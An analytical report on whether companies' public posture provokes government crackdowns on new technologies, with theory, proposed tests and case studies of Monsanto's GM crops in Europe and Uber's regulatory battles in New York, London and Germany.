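# How industry public posture has provoked state backlash against emerging technologies

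## Public posture, state backlash and how to test the link

Governments often act against the companies behind a new technology, and when they do, commentators often blame the companies' manners. They say that a founder boasted, lectured officials or ignored them, and that the officials responded with a ban, a lawsuit or a new law. Commentators gave this explanation when Chinese financial regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, the payments business of Alibaba founder Jack Ma, days after he criticised them in a speech. They said the same about Uber, which offered rides in many cities before asking permission, and they now say it about the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

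A company's public posture is how it presents itself to officials and the public through speeches, advertising, testimony, open defiance, apologies and silences. State backlash is adverse action by a government body beyond routine supervision, such as a licence refusal, a blacklisting or a restrictive new law. The two are hard to link because posture usually accompanies conduct or harm that could also explain the backlash. Suppose a scooter-rental firm leaves its scooters on the pavement without a permit, pedestrians trip over them and are hurt, and the chief executive publicly calls the mayor out of touch. The injuries are harm, operating without a permit is conduct, and only the remark about the mayor is posture. If the city then bans the scooters, the remark will attract the most press attention, whatever the reason for the ban.

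The company's public posture caused the ban only if the city would have tolerated a politer company with the same injuries and no permit. Even if it would not have, the remark may have been a trigger, an event that determines when the state acts, whether or not it would have acted anyway. Or the remark may have made the ban harsher, or determined which of several scooter firms the city targeted.

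### How posture could matter

The simplest possibility is that officials take offence and punish a company for what it said rather than what it did. Some American politicians have been fairly open about this. *Electoral costs of political retaliation* (Myers, Wander and McGrath, 2025) recounts how Disney called in 2022 for the repeal of a Florida law restricting teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity. Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, soon signed a bill dissolving the special district that had given the company tax benefits and powers of self-government for five decades. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, told Amazon she would fight to break up big technology companies "so you're not powerful enough to heckle senators with snotty tweets". Officials may criticise a company as loudly as they like, but Protect Democracy's *Punishing Corporate Expression* draws the line at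 using the power of the state to punish it for lawful speech.

Companies may hold their tongues for fear of this even if it seldom happens. Rose (2026), in *Suing the SEC*, uses that fear to help explain why firms so rarely took the US Securities and Exchange Commission to court before the 2010s. She keeps to words, but the core of her argument fits in an inequality. A firm sues only when

pV > L + qD

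where p is its chance of winning, V the regulatory cost that a win would spare it, L the legal fees and disruption, q the chance (as the firm sees it) that the regulator will take revenge, and D the value of the favours the regulator could withhold. (Rose adds another cost, the free ride that competitors get from one firm's victory.) D is large at the Commission because so much of what firms want from it depends on its discretion. It has shrunk as firms have found more money in private markets, and Rose counts this among the reasons that lawsuits have multiplied. She does not measure q, and there is some evidence that it is small in other places. Coglianese, in *Litigating Within Relationships*, found that the outside groups with the most sustained relationships with the US Environmental Protection Agency were also the likeliest to sue it. A lawsuit through the usual channels may of course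 annoy an official less than a speech does.

Evidence from China bears closely on whether regulators punish firms for their attitude. Zhang (2018), in *Strategic Public Shaming*, used press coverage and interviews to study antitrust cases at the National Development and Reform Commission, and found that how the commission publicised an investigation depended on how cooperative the firm had been. She then ran event studies, which compare a company's share price with the price predicted from the wider market's movements, and found significant falls after the commission went public. A firm's attitude therefore had consequences, but Zhang studied cooperation during an investigation, not public criticism of the state, and the penalty she measured was publicity.

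Myers and her colleagues tested whether officials lose public support when they retaliate against a business. They showed Americans a mock news report in which a state's largest business criticises a bill and the governor either carries on, rebukes the business in public, or retaliates by stripping its tax benefits, urging a boycott and proposing a law to block its expansion. They randomly varied the governor's response and whether he belonged to the respondent's own party, with 528 people in February 2024 and 490 more in a repeat that April. Retaliation cut support for the governor's actions by 4.97 points on a 20-point scale, about as much as sharing his party added (5.01). It also cut willingness to re-elect him by about 4 points among members of his own party and 2 among opponents. The verbal rebuke made no detectable difference. The participants were voters rather than regulators, and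 the report told them that the governor meant to hurt the company. Given these results, real officials have good reason not to announce such an intention, and they seldom do.

A regulator may also react to a company's tone without taking offence. No inspectorate can check everything, so it has to guess which companies will comply unwatched, and tone is evidence. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, draw here on the political scientist John Scholz, who modelled enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The company can comply or evade, and the regulator can persuade or prosecute. With the payoffs from Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, a company earns 3 points a round while both sides cooperate, 5 when it cheats a trusting regulator, and 1 when it evades and the regulator prosecutes. If the regulator trusts at first and then copies the company's last move, a persistent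 cheat earns 5, 1 and 1 over three rounds, a total of 7, while an honest company earns 9. Ayres and Braithwaite call this strategy, known as tit-for-tat, "provokable but forgiving". They build it into an enforcement pyramid, with persuasion at the base and rarer, harsher sanctions towards the top.

On this view, a chief executive who announces that the rules are obsolete is inviting the regulator to skip the base of the pyramid. But a tit-for-tat regulator responds to evasion, so posture matters only as far as it predicts conduct, and a rude company that complies should have little to fear. Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that a regulator who relies mostly on punishment breeds an organised culture of resistance among businesses, so defiance may be the result of a crackdown rather than its cause.

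Whether regulators behave this way is less clear. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker measured how firms perceived an agency's reactions throughout an investigation and found little evidence of tit-for-tat. Where it did occur, they found a little evidence that it changed firms' behavior but none that it changed their attitudes. Parker and Nielsen (2011) reported results that support the theory, but only a minority of the businesses they studied saw Australia's competition regulator as responsive.

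An industry's public posture could also provoke backlash by drawing public attention. Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, argued that managers often get to write the rules that govern them, because they lobby well and legislators defer to them. This works while few people are watching. Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, quote his summary: "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means public attention. A company that picks a public fight gives reporters a story and so loses the advantage of going unnoticed, even if nobody in government feels insulted.

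Business can still sometimes win when an issue attracts public attention. In a later essay, *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) cites two Swiss referendum campaigns. Business associations lost the one on executive pay but won the one on inheritance tax by persuading the press that the tax would kill small firms. He also describes governments playing companies off against each other once an issue becomes prominent, as David Cameron's coalition did with the large British banks after the financial crisis. In *The Price of Political Ties*, Baldwin, Iwasaki and colleagues (2026) found that companies withdrew visible political donations when an issue flared up and resumed them once public attention had faded, which left policymakers' financial incentives unchanged.

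That makes timing important, which is the subject of political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon described three mostly separate streams: the problems people worry about, the proposals specialists have already worked out, and the political mood. Occasionally the streams join, and officials who have long promoted a proposal briefly have a chance to get it passed. He called this a policy window. A scandal or an insolent speech could open one, in which case the company affected when the state acted but not why. Culpepper and Taeku Lee make a related claim about voters in their book *Billionaire Backlash*, the subject of Grossmann's interview *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (2026). In a conversation published by the Kellogg Institute, Culpepper describes scandals as revealing a latent desire for economic regulation. If so, the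 demand existed before the scandal. During a scandal, it will be hard to tell whether it has opened a window or changed people's minds, because that depends on what officials and voters wanted beforehand.

### Explanations that leave posture out

All of this has to compete with duller explanations. The dullest is that the product hurt people and the state did its job. A variant does not even need the injury. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, traces a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation from the printing press through the elevator to ChatGPT. If new technologies attract laws at a certain age whatever their makers say, a boastful speech in year five will look like the cause of a law in year six. (Dickinson is arguing against technology-specific laws, so he has some interest in finding panic behind them rather than injury.)

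The effects of a company's size and its posture are hard to separate. A big company affects more people, which gives regulators more reason to act, and it also risks less by being rude. Warren mentioned both when she threatened Amazon.

Competitors can also prompt state action against a firm. Regulatory capture is regulation that serves the firms it ought to restrain. Dickinson cites the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries as a rule acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit, though Ayres and Braithwaite distinguish three forms of capture and think some capture can leave the public better off. A captured regulator can still be harsh towards newcomers. Competitors can also target a particular rival. *Persuasion in the Political Marketplace* (Barber, Giustiziero and Weschle, 2026) models and tests "snitching", in which firms give regulators information about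 a rival's possible violations in the hope of getting the rival fined. An investigation that seems to follow from a founder's interview may therefore have started with a competitor's tip.

*The Political Economy of Anti Bribery Enforcement* found that election cycles also affected enforcement, mainly against foreign firms. It covers 8,677 listed companies from 1985 to 2017 and uses the timing of US Senate elections, which no company controls, to isolate the effect of politics. Changes in political mood can have even larger effects. Ayres and Braithwaite report that the Environmental Protection Agency's enforcement actions under the Clean Water Act had fallen to 27 percent of their 1977 peak by 1982, but were 30 percent above the 1977 level in 1984. They attribute the rebound to a backlash against deregulation, not to anything polluters said in public. Deferring to those in power can also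 be risky once power changes hands. Hoffman (2026), in *Corporate America's Trump bet at risk as Democrats threaten probes*, described companies that had courted President Trump and now faced threats of investigation from his opponents.

### Defiance as a business plan

Behaviour that looks like overreach is sometimes a company's deliberate strategy. Pollman and Barry (2017) coined the term in their title, *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, for building a company whose success depends on getting the law changed. Their examples include Airbnb, the fantasy-sports company DraftKings, and Tesla, which had to fight state laws because it sold cars directly to buyers. The method is roughly to start in a legal grey area and grow fast enough to be "too big to ban" by the time regulators respond. If regulators act anyway, the company asks its users to complain to their politicians.

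This reverses Culpepper's argument. A regulatory entrepreneur wants salience and bets that satisfied customers will make more noise than worried officials, which is reasonable when the benefits are visible and the harms fall on people other than the customers. Some scholars view the practice favorably. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) finds that it offers overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback. Less visible pressure can also work. According to *Influence by Intimidation*, a firm can lobby just to show a regulator how much trouble it could make later, and there is evidence that regulators respond by dropping early plans and withdrawing published proposals. For companies like these, a crackdown may be a risk they knowingly took, so it is useful to compare how often the strategy provokes one with how often it succeeds.

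### Four tests

One test is to check what officials had already drafted before the provocation. If a bill, consultation paper or open investigation predates it, the company's words did not supply the idea. They may still have mattered, because governments draft many things they never pass. Comparing drafts from before and after the provocation can help show whether they did. If the penalties doubled in the weeks after a speech and nothing else had changed, the speech is a plausible reason for the increase.

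The next place to look is officials' own records, such as minutes, internal emails and court filings. If an official writes that a company needs to be taught a lesson, that nearly settles whether the state was retaliating. Records that mention only consumer protection don't rule out retaliation, because admitting to it loses votes and can lose a court case.

A third test is to compare the company with similar firms that took a different posture. If the state treated a courteous rival with the same product in the same way, the rude company's posture probably had little effect. But one company's behaviour can provoke a law that covers its whole industry. The law then restricts the courteous rival too, and the comparison wrongly makes the rude company's posture look unimportant.

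The final test is whether an apology changed the outcome. If officials acted because they were offended, they should soften when the company apologises, even if it changes nothing else. If they were responding tit-for-tat to the company's conduct, they should soften only when it starts to comply. If they had wanted the measure for years, they should not soften at all. Companies tend to apologise and make concessions in the same week, so the test works best when one comes without the other.

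None of these tests corrects for bias in how people choose cases. If a government cracked down on one in ten of 80 brash technology companies and one in ten of 20 polite ones, posture would make no difference. Yet eight of the ten companies it hit would be brash, and anyone who studied only those ten might well conclude that brashness is dangerous. Hindsight makes this worse, because after a crackdown journalists search the company's old interviews for the provocation, and nobody does this for companies the state left alone. Studying crackdowns can show how posture and state action were connected in each case, but not how likely a defiant company is to suffer one. That would also require data on the polite companies that governments hit and the defiant ones they left alone. The second group is especially hard to count, because a regulator who quietly drops a plan leaves very little to report.

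## Monsanto and genetically modified crops in Europe, 1996–2006

Monsanto, a chemical company from St Louis, Missouri, spent the 1980s and 1990s turning itself into a biotechnology business. Its scientists engineered a soybean to survive Roundup, the company's weedkiller, so that farmers could spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. In the autumn of 1996 the beans began to reach Europe, mixed into ordinary shipments of American soya.

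British shops had sold a cheese made with an enzyme from genetically modified (GM) yeast since the early 1990s, and two supermarket chains added a GM tomato paste in 1995–96. *The ‘Great GM Food Debate’* (Durant and Lindsey, 2000), a report for the British Parliament's science office, found that consumers had accepted both fairly well. Retailers had taken care to label those products, but they could not label the modified soya. Monsanto insisted that nobody could keep the modified beans apart from the rest, as Marketing Week's *Monsanto tackles a sceptical public* reported in 1997. Modified beans made up only 2 percent of the first harvest, but about 60 percent of the food on supermarket shelves contained soya in some form.

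Retailers objected to the industry's attitude as well as to the shipping of unseparated beans. According to BioWorld, one told a pollster working for Monsanto that the public had in effect heard "Here it is, lump it".

### The 1998 advertising campaign

Monsanto hired Bartle Bogle Hegarty, a London advertising agency, and another agency in Paris to work out how to win consumers over. Marketing Week immediately warned that adverts meant to reassure people might raise worries they had never had. Monsanto's head of European public relations admitted to the magazine that the company should have started a couple of years earlier.

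The British adverts ran in newspapers in the summer of 1998 and cost £1 million. They were aimed at what edie's *Leaked memo shows “collapse of public support” for GM crops* calls the "upper socio-economic segment" of society. According to Reuters Events' *Monsanto was hit by a negative media frenzy in the UK*, the headline described biotechnology as a matter of opinions and added that "Monsanto believes you should hear all of them". The text underneath promised cheaper crops, less pesticide and a cleaner environment.

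The Advertising Standards Authority, the British advertising industry's watchdog, had opened an inquiry into Monsanto's adverts by late June, after 12 complaints. It upheld four complaints in August 1999. One concerned the claim that Monsanto had rigorously tested its crops throughout a 20-year history in biotechnology. *Watchdog tells Monsanto to stop making GM safety claim*, in The Independent, reported that the authority's scientific advisers found that before 1983 the company had been developing techniques, not checking their effects on people or the environment. Two more concerned adverts that could have led readers to think Britain had approved Monsanto's GM tomatoes and potatoes. The last concerned quotations from academics that did not indicate that experts disagreed. Monsanto (1999) apologised, said it had not allowed enough for the difference between British and American culture,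 and pointed out that the authority had dismissed most of the complaints, including those about environmental benefits.

Stanley Greenberg, who had also polled for Bill Clinton and Tony Blair, tracked British opinion for Monsanto, and Greenpeace obtained his memos in November 1998. According to BioWorld, the share of people who found GM food unacceptable had risen from 38 percent in October 1997 to 51 percent in September 1998. FWi's *Public are against GM food, admits Monsanto study* (1998) put the starting figure at 35 percent.

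Public opinion was already turning against genetic modification before Monsanto's advertising campaign in the summer of 1998. BioWorld reported that negative views of the term "genetic modification" rose from 36 percent in October 1997 to 44 percent in May 1998 and 50 percent that September. The increase was more than a point a month before the campaign and about a point and a half a month during it. This slight acceleration may not be due to the adverts, because in the same summer the Prince of Wales questioned GM crops in public, the government's wildlife advisers called for a three-year moratorium, and a television documentary reported that GM potatoes had harmed rats. Nobody polled a comparable country without the adverts, so their effect can't be determined from these figures.

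Opinion had improved among the people Monsanto was paying to reach. Greenberg found growing support among members of parliament, civil servants and the wealthier classes, and 70 percent of the MPs he surveyed reacted positively to GM foods.

### The approval freeze, 1998–2004

Austria and Luxembourg had by then banned GM crops that the European Union had approved. In 1998 France put a GM maize on hold and Denmark slowed commercial planting, according to The Irish Times' *Genetic crop giants begin to feel the frost in Europe*, which describes British unease as spreading to other governments. BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999) noted that the EU as a whole had approved no GM crop since April 1998, which was before the adverts ran. The plan for a stricter law on releasing modified organisms was older still. CORDIS's *Commissioner calls for explanation of GMO hypocrisy*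 reported after a ministers' meeting in June 1999 that the law had been in the pipeline for more than a year and a half. The advertising campaign therefore did not give governments the idea of restricting GM crops.

The June meeting made the stoppage semi-official. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would have new authorisations suspended until the European Commission produced full rules on labelling and traceability. Seven other countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, promised to authorise nothing that had not been shown to be harmless. Both statements, reproduced in full in eu.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), refer to restoring public trust and protecting European ecosystems. Neither mentions Monsanto or the behaviour of any company. Governments would hardly admit to offence in a formal declaration, but the labelling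 rules the first group demanded fit the complaint about unlabelled soya.

Britain did not sign up to the moratorium. Michael Meacher, then environment minister, told Parliament that the government doubted the legal case for it and preferred to revise the existing law quickly (Hansard, 1999). The British government was among those least willing to join the freeze, even though Monsanto had run its million-pound campaign in Britain and the country had some of Europe's most hostile newspapers.

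The new rules came in 2003 and took full effect in April 2004. Producers had to label all food made from GM crops, including oils, and firms had to pass on records of GM ingredients at every stage from import to shop. A month later the Commission ended the freeze by approving imports of a GM sweetcorn known as Bt11. Its maker had applied in February 1999, and Europeans had been eating processed products from the same maize line for years. Times Higher Education's *Commission authorises import of canned GM-sweet corn under new strict labelling conditions* (2004) reports that six governments voted in favour, six voted against and three abstained. This left the decision to the Commission. Denmark, France, Greece and Luxembourg, four of the five that had demanded labelling in 1999, voted no even though they now had it, so labelling was evidently not all they wanted.

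Bt11 belonged to Syngenta, a Swiss company. The freeze had held up its products as well as Monsanto's, so officials were not singling out the firm with the worst reputation. Within days Syngenta announced that it would not sell the sweetcorn, because food companies were unwilling to use it.

The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The EU denied that any moratorium existed. In September 2006 the WTO's panel found that there had been one from June 1999 to August 2003, and that both the moratorium and the handling of 24 of the 27 individual products in dispute had caused "undue delays". It did not find that the EU had broken the rules on scientific evidence through the moratorium. USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* also records a more damaging finding, that the bans individual countries had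 imposed on approved crops lacked a proper risk assessment.

### Shapiro's apology

In October 1999 Robert Shapiro, Monsanto's chief executive, spoke by satellite to a Greenpeace business conference in London. He had just written to the president of the Rockefeller Foundation, promising not to commercialise seeds engineered to produce sterile plants, which campaigners called "terminator" seeds. Maclean's *Genetically Modified Food Debate* (1999) reported that he told his opponents Monsanto had "irritated and antagonized more people than we have persuaded". According to Kingsnorth's *Bob's Box of Tricks* (1999), he also conceded that people had understandably taken the company's enthusiasm for "condescension or indeed arrogance". Kingsnorth was unimpressed, and quoted an in-house newspaper that showed Monsanto still buying up seed companies and promoting Roundup to small farmers in Vietnam.

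The apology had no visible effect on governments. The freeze continued for more than four years, and Monsanto effectively shut its European GM business in 2003. This suggests that officials were not acting mainly out of offence, but it is weak evidence, because Shapiro apologised to Greenpeace and not to any government. He also gave up a technology that was still at the conceptual stage, whereas the ministers wanted labelling and traceability.

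In Spencer Stuart's *Seeding the future* (2012), Shapiro was asked whether a different approach would have mattered. He replied, "We don't get to play it over", but said he wished he had shown more transparency and humility.

### Mad cows, rats and supermarkets

The most obvious alternative to arrogance as an explanation for the backlash is bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. In March 1996, after years of official reassurance, the British health secretary announced that infected beef was the most likely source of a new and fatal human brain disease. The GM soya arrived a few months later. Greenberg told Monsanto that the public had still not regained its trust in food regulators, and people in his earlier focus groups became less willing to accept the company's seed when they heard that British agencies had approved it.

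Durant and Lindsey treat BSE and GM soya together as the turning point. They judge that until 1996 most Britons thought the benefits of GM food slightly outweighed the risks. They also found that a quarter of newspaper articles on GM food in January 1999 mentioned BSE, which shows that journalists made the connection, and readers may well have made it too. Peter Melchett, who ran Greenpeace in Britain, thought the BSE explanation "extraordinarily Anglo-centric", because people also opposed GM food in countries such as Japan where BSE had not been an issue.

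The Pusztai affair came too late to have helped cause the freeze. Arpad Pusztai, a food scientist, said on television in August 1998 that GM potatoes damaged rats' immune systems, and his institute suspended him for announcing unpublished results. In February 1999 The Guardian printed a letter from about 20 scientists supporting him, and GM food led the national news for over a week. Durant and Lindsey call the letter a trigger and think another event might have had the same effect. By then the Daily Mail and the Daily Express, which were competing for the same readers, were already campaigning, and the Conservative opposition had broken with a long cross-party consensus on biotechnology.

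Monsanto's manner seems to have done the most damage among supermarkets. Iceland, a frozen-food chain, dropped GM ingredients from its own-label products in April 1998, before the adverts, and by May 1999 seven European chains had taken similar steps. In September 1998 Greenberg's team interviewed managers at six British retailers. They resented Monsanto for leaving them to win public acceptance on its behalf and would have preferred the government to step in. In a memo written for Monsanto, Greenberg described them as "very open to a moratorium that would get them off the front lines". The memo shows an unusually clear link between a company's behaviour and a demand for state action. But the managers were angry about unlabelled soya as well as Monsanto's tone, and the British government did not do what they hoped.

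Some of Monsanto's sympathisers blamed its attitude. John Deben, a former Conservative minister then known as John Gummer, recalls in *Food for Thought* warning a senior Monsanto man in the late 1990s that the company was losing Europe. The man replied that Monsanto had given money to Clinton's campaign, so Clinton would tell Blair to let the food in. Deben believes this arrogance ensured the company's downfall. But he was out of office by the time governments froze approvals, and he had been agriculture minister during part of the BSE crisis, so he is not the most neutral judge of whether Monsanto's attitude or BSE did more harm. Melchett suspected that the industry liked to blame heavy-handed Americans because doing so spared the technology itself, and a former Monsanto employee agreed.

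Schurman and Munro's *Fighting for the Future of Food*, the fullest scholarly account, treats the industry's posture as a secondary cause of the backlash. It credits a small international network of activists with changing how people saw GM crops and closing markets to them. *Activism and the new agricultural biotechnologies* (2010), which summarizes their argument, attributes the industry's hype to its "lifeworld", a shared culture in which scientists' excitement spread to managers who had millions invested. This overselling gave the activists "room to maneuver". On this account, the industry's arrogance made campaigning easier, but it would not have been enough without activists who had their own analysis.

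### The same company elsewhere

Monsanto was not much humbler in the United States. Eichenwald, Kolata and Petersen (2001) reported in the New York Times that the company lobbied the Reagan White House in 1986 for regulation to reassure the public, and planned to recruit its critics as advisers. Shapiro dropped this gradual approach after he took over the agricultural division in 1990. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration adopted the policy the industry wanted, which let companies decide whether to test new foods and did not require labels. Will Carpenter, who had run Monsanto's biotechnology strategy, later blamed "arrogance and incompetence".

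By 2001, perhaps half of American groceries contained modified ingredients. Several dairy states had moved to ban a hormone that made cows give more milk, but there had been nothing like the European freeze. According to The Independent's *It's hard to swallow*, an American witness told British MPs that consumers at home had great faith in their regulators, then admitted that without labels they had no idea when they were eating GM food. Jeremy Rifkin, the activist who led the opposition, said that the 1992 American policy helped him recruit groups in more than 30 countries, and that compulsory tests and labels would have made this harder.

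The Netherlands offers a comparison within the EU. Holder (1999) says in *Selling a Revolution*, a campaigner's account critical of Monsanto, that the company's Dutch consultants worked discreetly. A food-industry body took officials to St Louis in 1995, and the consultants briefed journalists six months before the soya arrived, hoping they would be bored with the story by then. Public debate stayed muted, much as Culpepper's argument about quiet politics would predict. The Dutch government still joined the seven countries that took the precautionary line in 1999. In 2004 it voted to approve Bt11, as did the British government.

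## Uber and the cities that restricted it, 2011–2025

Uber, an American company whose phone app connects passengers with nearby drivers, often opened in a city without approval, whereas Monsanto's modified soya had European approval when it arrived. Uber carried its first passengers in San Francisco in June 2010, reached New York and Paris in 2011, and by late 2017 was operating in more than 700 cities in 84 countries. Because it behaved in much the same way in most of them, it is unusually useful for comparing how governments respond to the same provocation.

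### Launching first

Uber openly practised regulatory entrepreneurship, and Kathleen Thelen describes the usual sequence in *Regulating Uber* (2018). Uber started with expensive chauffeured cars, which raised few legal problems. It soon added a cheap service, UberX in the United States and UberPop in Europe, in which people without a commercial licence drove their own cars. Taxi companies nearly always objected at once, but officials needed time to work out what the existing rules allowed. Meanwhile, Uber offered discounts to passengers and bonuses to drivers. More drivers meant shorter waits, which attracted more passengers and, in turn, more drivers. When a city proposed restrictions, Uber asked its customers to email their representatives or sign a petition, a tactic TikTok later borrowed.

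Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and chief executive, made the company's combative manner famous. On stage at a technology conference in May 2014, he compared Uber to an election candidate whose opponent was "an a--hole named taxi", as International Business Times printed it, and promised to expose the taxi business as dangerous and evil. His target was a competitor, not the government, but taxi owners often had good connections in local politics. A year later, *5-Year Anniversary Remarks from Uber CEO Travis Kalanick* presented Uber more gently, as something that "complements and improves" the transport cities already had.

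Some of Uber's most provocative conduct was secret, including its use of Greyball, software that kept inspectors from booking its cars and so from gathering evidence against it. The New York Times revealed the software in March 2017, after Uber had used it for about three years (Vanian 2017, *Uber Has Reportedly Evaded Authorities With a Secret Program*). Portland, Oregon, then investigated. Fortune's *Portland Says Uber Used Dirty Tricks* (2017) reported that Uber had opened there without permits in December 2014 and used Greyball to evade 16 officials, stopping only after the city approved its service the following April. Portland imposed no fine, although its transport officials recommended stricter enforcement. Firstpost's *Uber used software to intentionally evade 16 government officials in Portland* reported that investigators found no evidence of similar tactics at Lyft, Uber's main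 American rival, and that the US Justice Department had opened a criminal inquiry into Greyball.

The Uber Files, a leak of internal records from 2013 to 2017, showed in 2022 how executives had privately discussed their methods. The Guardian obtained the records and shared them with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. When a consultant asked for advice on launching in Poland, Uber's chief European lobbyist, Mark MacGann, replied that Uber basically launches and then a regulatory and legal storm follows. During police and regulatory raids in at least six countries, staff disconnected their computers from the company's servers to keep investigators from reading its files. In January 2016, after taxi drivers' protests in Paris had turned violent, Kalanick discussed a counter-demonstration with colleagues and wrote, "Violence guarantee[s] success". His spokeswoman denied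 that he had ever wanted to exploit violence at the expense of drivers' safety. Uber said it had become a different company since he left in 2017.

The Uber Files are better evidence of Uber's strategy of courting politicians while defying regulators than of how its tone affected governments at the time, because officials had not seen the internal messages. Uber had a proposed lobbying budget of $90 million for 2016, and its executives met public officials more than 100 times between 2014 and 2016. After Dutch authorities had raided Uber's Amsterdam office, Mark Rutte, then the Dutch prime minister, told Kalanick in 2016 that people saw the company as aggressive, and suggested that stressing the positives would make it seem "cuddly".

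### New York, 2015 and 2018

Uber's drivers in New York held licences from the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission, so the dispute there was mostly about how many cars the city should allow. According to WNYC's *The Fight Between City Hall And Uber*, the number of licensed black cars, the category Uber's drivers used, had grown from about 10,000 to more than 28,000 in 18 months. Mayor Bill de Blasio blamed this growth for worsening traffic in Manhattan, and in the summer of 2015 he backed a bill to sharply restrict new licences until the city finished a traffic study or the end of August 2016, whichever came first.

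On 16 July Uber added a "de Blasio" tab to its app, showing the long waits it predicted under the cap (Fortune, 2015). The accompanying message asked users to email the mayor and the city council and "Say 'NO' to de Blasio's Uber!" (The Washington Times, 2015). Uber also bought television adverts arguing that the cap would hurt New Yorkers who weren't white. According to WNYC's *To Fight City Hall, Uber Plays to Race* (2015), some of the consultants behind the adverts had used the same approach to make de Blasio back down over charter schools the year before. By then Uber had 2 million members in the city and was adding 25,000 a week. On 22 July the city dropped the cap and settled for a four-month study (The Daily Beast, *Uber Beats City Hall*, 2015).

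Uber's campaign was the reverse of Culpepper's quiet politics. The company attracted as much attention as it could, mocked the mayor by name and won in six days. The city's case was also weak, which helped Uber. The city's finished study concluded that app-based cars had mostly replaced yellow taxi trips and were not causing the extra congestion, which NY1 (2016) described as officials essentially conceding that they had been wrong. But the city gave way six months before publishing the study, so the findings can't explain the retreat unless officials already suspected what they would be.

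The council finally passed a cap on 8 August 2018. It froze most new licences for a year and authorised minimum pay for drivers. Uber campaigned against the freeze, but conditions in the trade had changed. The city now had more than 100,000 for-hire vehicles. The price of a medallion, the permit a yellow cab needs, had fallen from about $1.3 million in 2014 to around $250,000 in 2016, by Thelen's figures, and many owner-drivers had borrowed heavily to buy theirs. Several professional drivers killed themselves in the months before the vote. Many Uber drivers were unhappy about their pay, so they now wanted some of the same things as the taxi drivers. *The politics of platform capitalism* (Seidl, 2022) studies the New York fights and concludes that whether regulation succeeds depends on how broad a coalition each side can mobilise, and that the narratives in circulation affect who joins.

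The timing of the council's 2018 cap makes it less likely that it was punishing Uber for rudeness. Uber was combative when it beat the mayor in 2015, but Kalanick had resigned in June 2017, and his successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, was making a point of being conciliatory. Resentment left over from 2015, or the sexual harassment allegations and other scandals of 2017, may still have made it easier to vote against Uber. *The politics of Uber* (Valdez, 2023) summarises an argument by Culpepper and Thelen that politicians risk less by regulating a platform once its customers stop trusting it, which could have applied to Uber in 2018. But the cap also covered Lyft, which had a friendlier reputation, and the distress among taxi drivers was much more visible than it had been in 2015.

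### London: an apology and two refusals

Uber entered London legally, with a five-year licence granted in 2012 by the transport authority, Transport for London (TfL). On 22 September 2017 TfL announced that it would not issue another. In a statement reproduced in EMTA's *Licensing decision on Uber London Limited* (2017), TfL said that the company was not "fit and proper" to hold a licence and that its approach and conduct showed "a lack of corporate responsibility". According to masstransit.network, TfL named four areas: how Uber reported serious criminal offences, how it obtained drivers' medical certificates, how it obtained their criminal-record checks, and how it explained its use of Greyball in London.

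The first three concern procedures meant to protect passengers. The Greyball complaint comes closest to being about posture, because TfL objected to what Uber had told it about the software. Whether a company is fit and proper under London's licensing law is partly a judgement of character, so TfL could count evasive answers against Uber, much as Ayres and Braithwaite's inspector would.

Mayor Sadiq Khan supported TfL's decision and said that private hire operators needed to play by the rules, according to the Greater London Authority. Uber's petition against the decision collected half a million signatures within hours, but TfL did not change its position. In Mayor of London's *Mayor responds to Uber petition* (2017), Khan replied that TfL had decided independently, although he chaired its board. In New York, Uber's customers had been writing to council members who would soon have to vote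 on the cap. In London, a licensing authority made the decision and a magistrate would hear any appeal. Uber could keep operating in the meantime, so its customers had not yet lost anything.

Three days after Transport for London (TfL) refused Uber a licence, Khosrowshahi published an open letter to Londoners apologising for the company's mistakes and saying it would appeal. TfL did not change its decision. Uber then reorganised its British management, began reporting alleged crimes directly to the police, and in June 2018 accepted in court that TfL had been right to refuse the licence on the evidence it had. The chief magistrate gave Uber a 15-month licence with conditions, instead of the five years it had originally sought. Uber regained its licence only after changing its conduct, but because the appeal was slow, the effects of the apology and the changed conduct are hard to separate completely.

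The second refusal by Transport for London (TfL) is stronger evidence. In September 2019 it gave Uber only two more months, with 20 conditions. In November it found that a change to Uber's systems had let unauthorised drivers put their photographs on other drivers' accounts and make at least 14,000 uninsured trips. TfL's *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper* quotes its licensing director, Helen Chapman, acknowledging that Uber had made improvements. Uber lost its licence even though it had been contrite throughout Khosrowshahi's two years in charge. A magistrate restored the licence for 18 months in September 2020, and TfL itself granted a 30-month licence in March 2022.

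In October 2020 TfL also refused a licence to Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company without Uber's notoriety, after finding that unlicensed drivers and vehicles had carried out more than 1,000 of its trips. Uber had a similar fault, so its abrasive manner was not necessary for a refusal. London's black-cab drivers had lobbied hard against Uber for years, which may have made TfL more vigilant.

### Bans and returns in continental Europe

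In Germany, competitors acted before the government did. According to Thelen, Uber launched a limousine service in Berlin in January 2013 and added UberPop in April 2014. Berlin taxi companies sued. Uber still expanded to Hamburg, where a court issued an injunction within days, and announced plans for Cologne, Stuttgart and Düsseldorf. Taxi Deutschland, a taxi-hailing service, sued for a nationwide ban, and a court granted an injunction in September 2014. Uber contested it, taxi companies ran sting operations against its drivers, and a Frankfurt court confirmed the ban in March 2015. Few drivers would take the risk, so passengers faced long waits even in Munich, and Uber never built the loyal customer base it had in New York.

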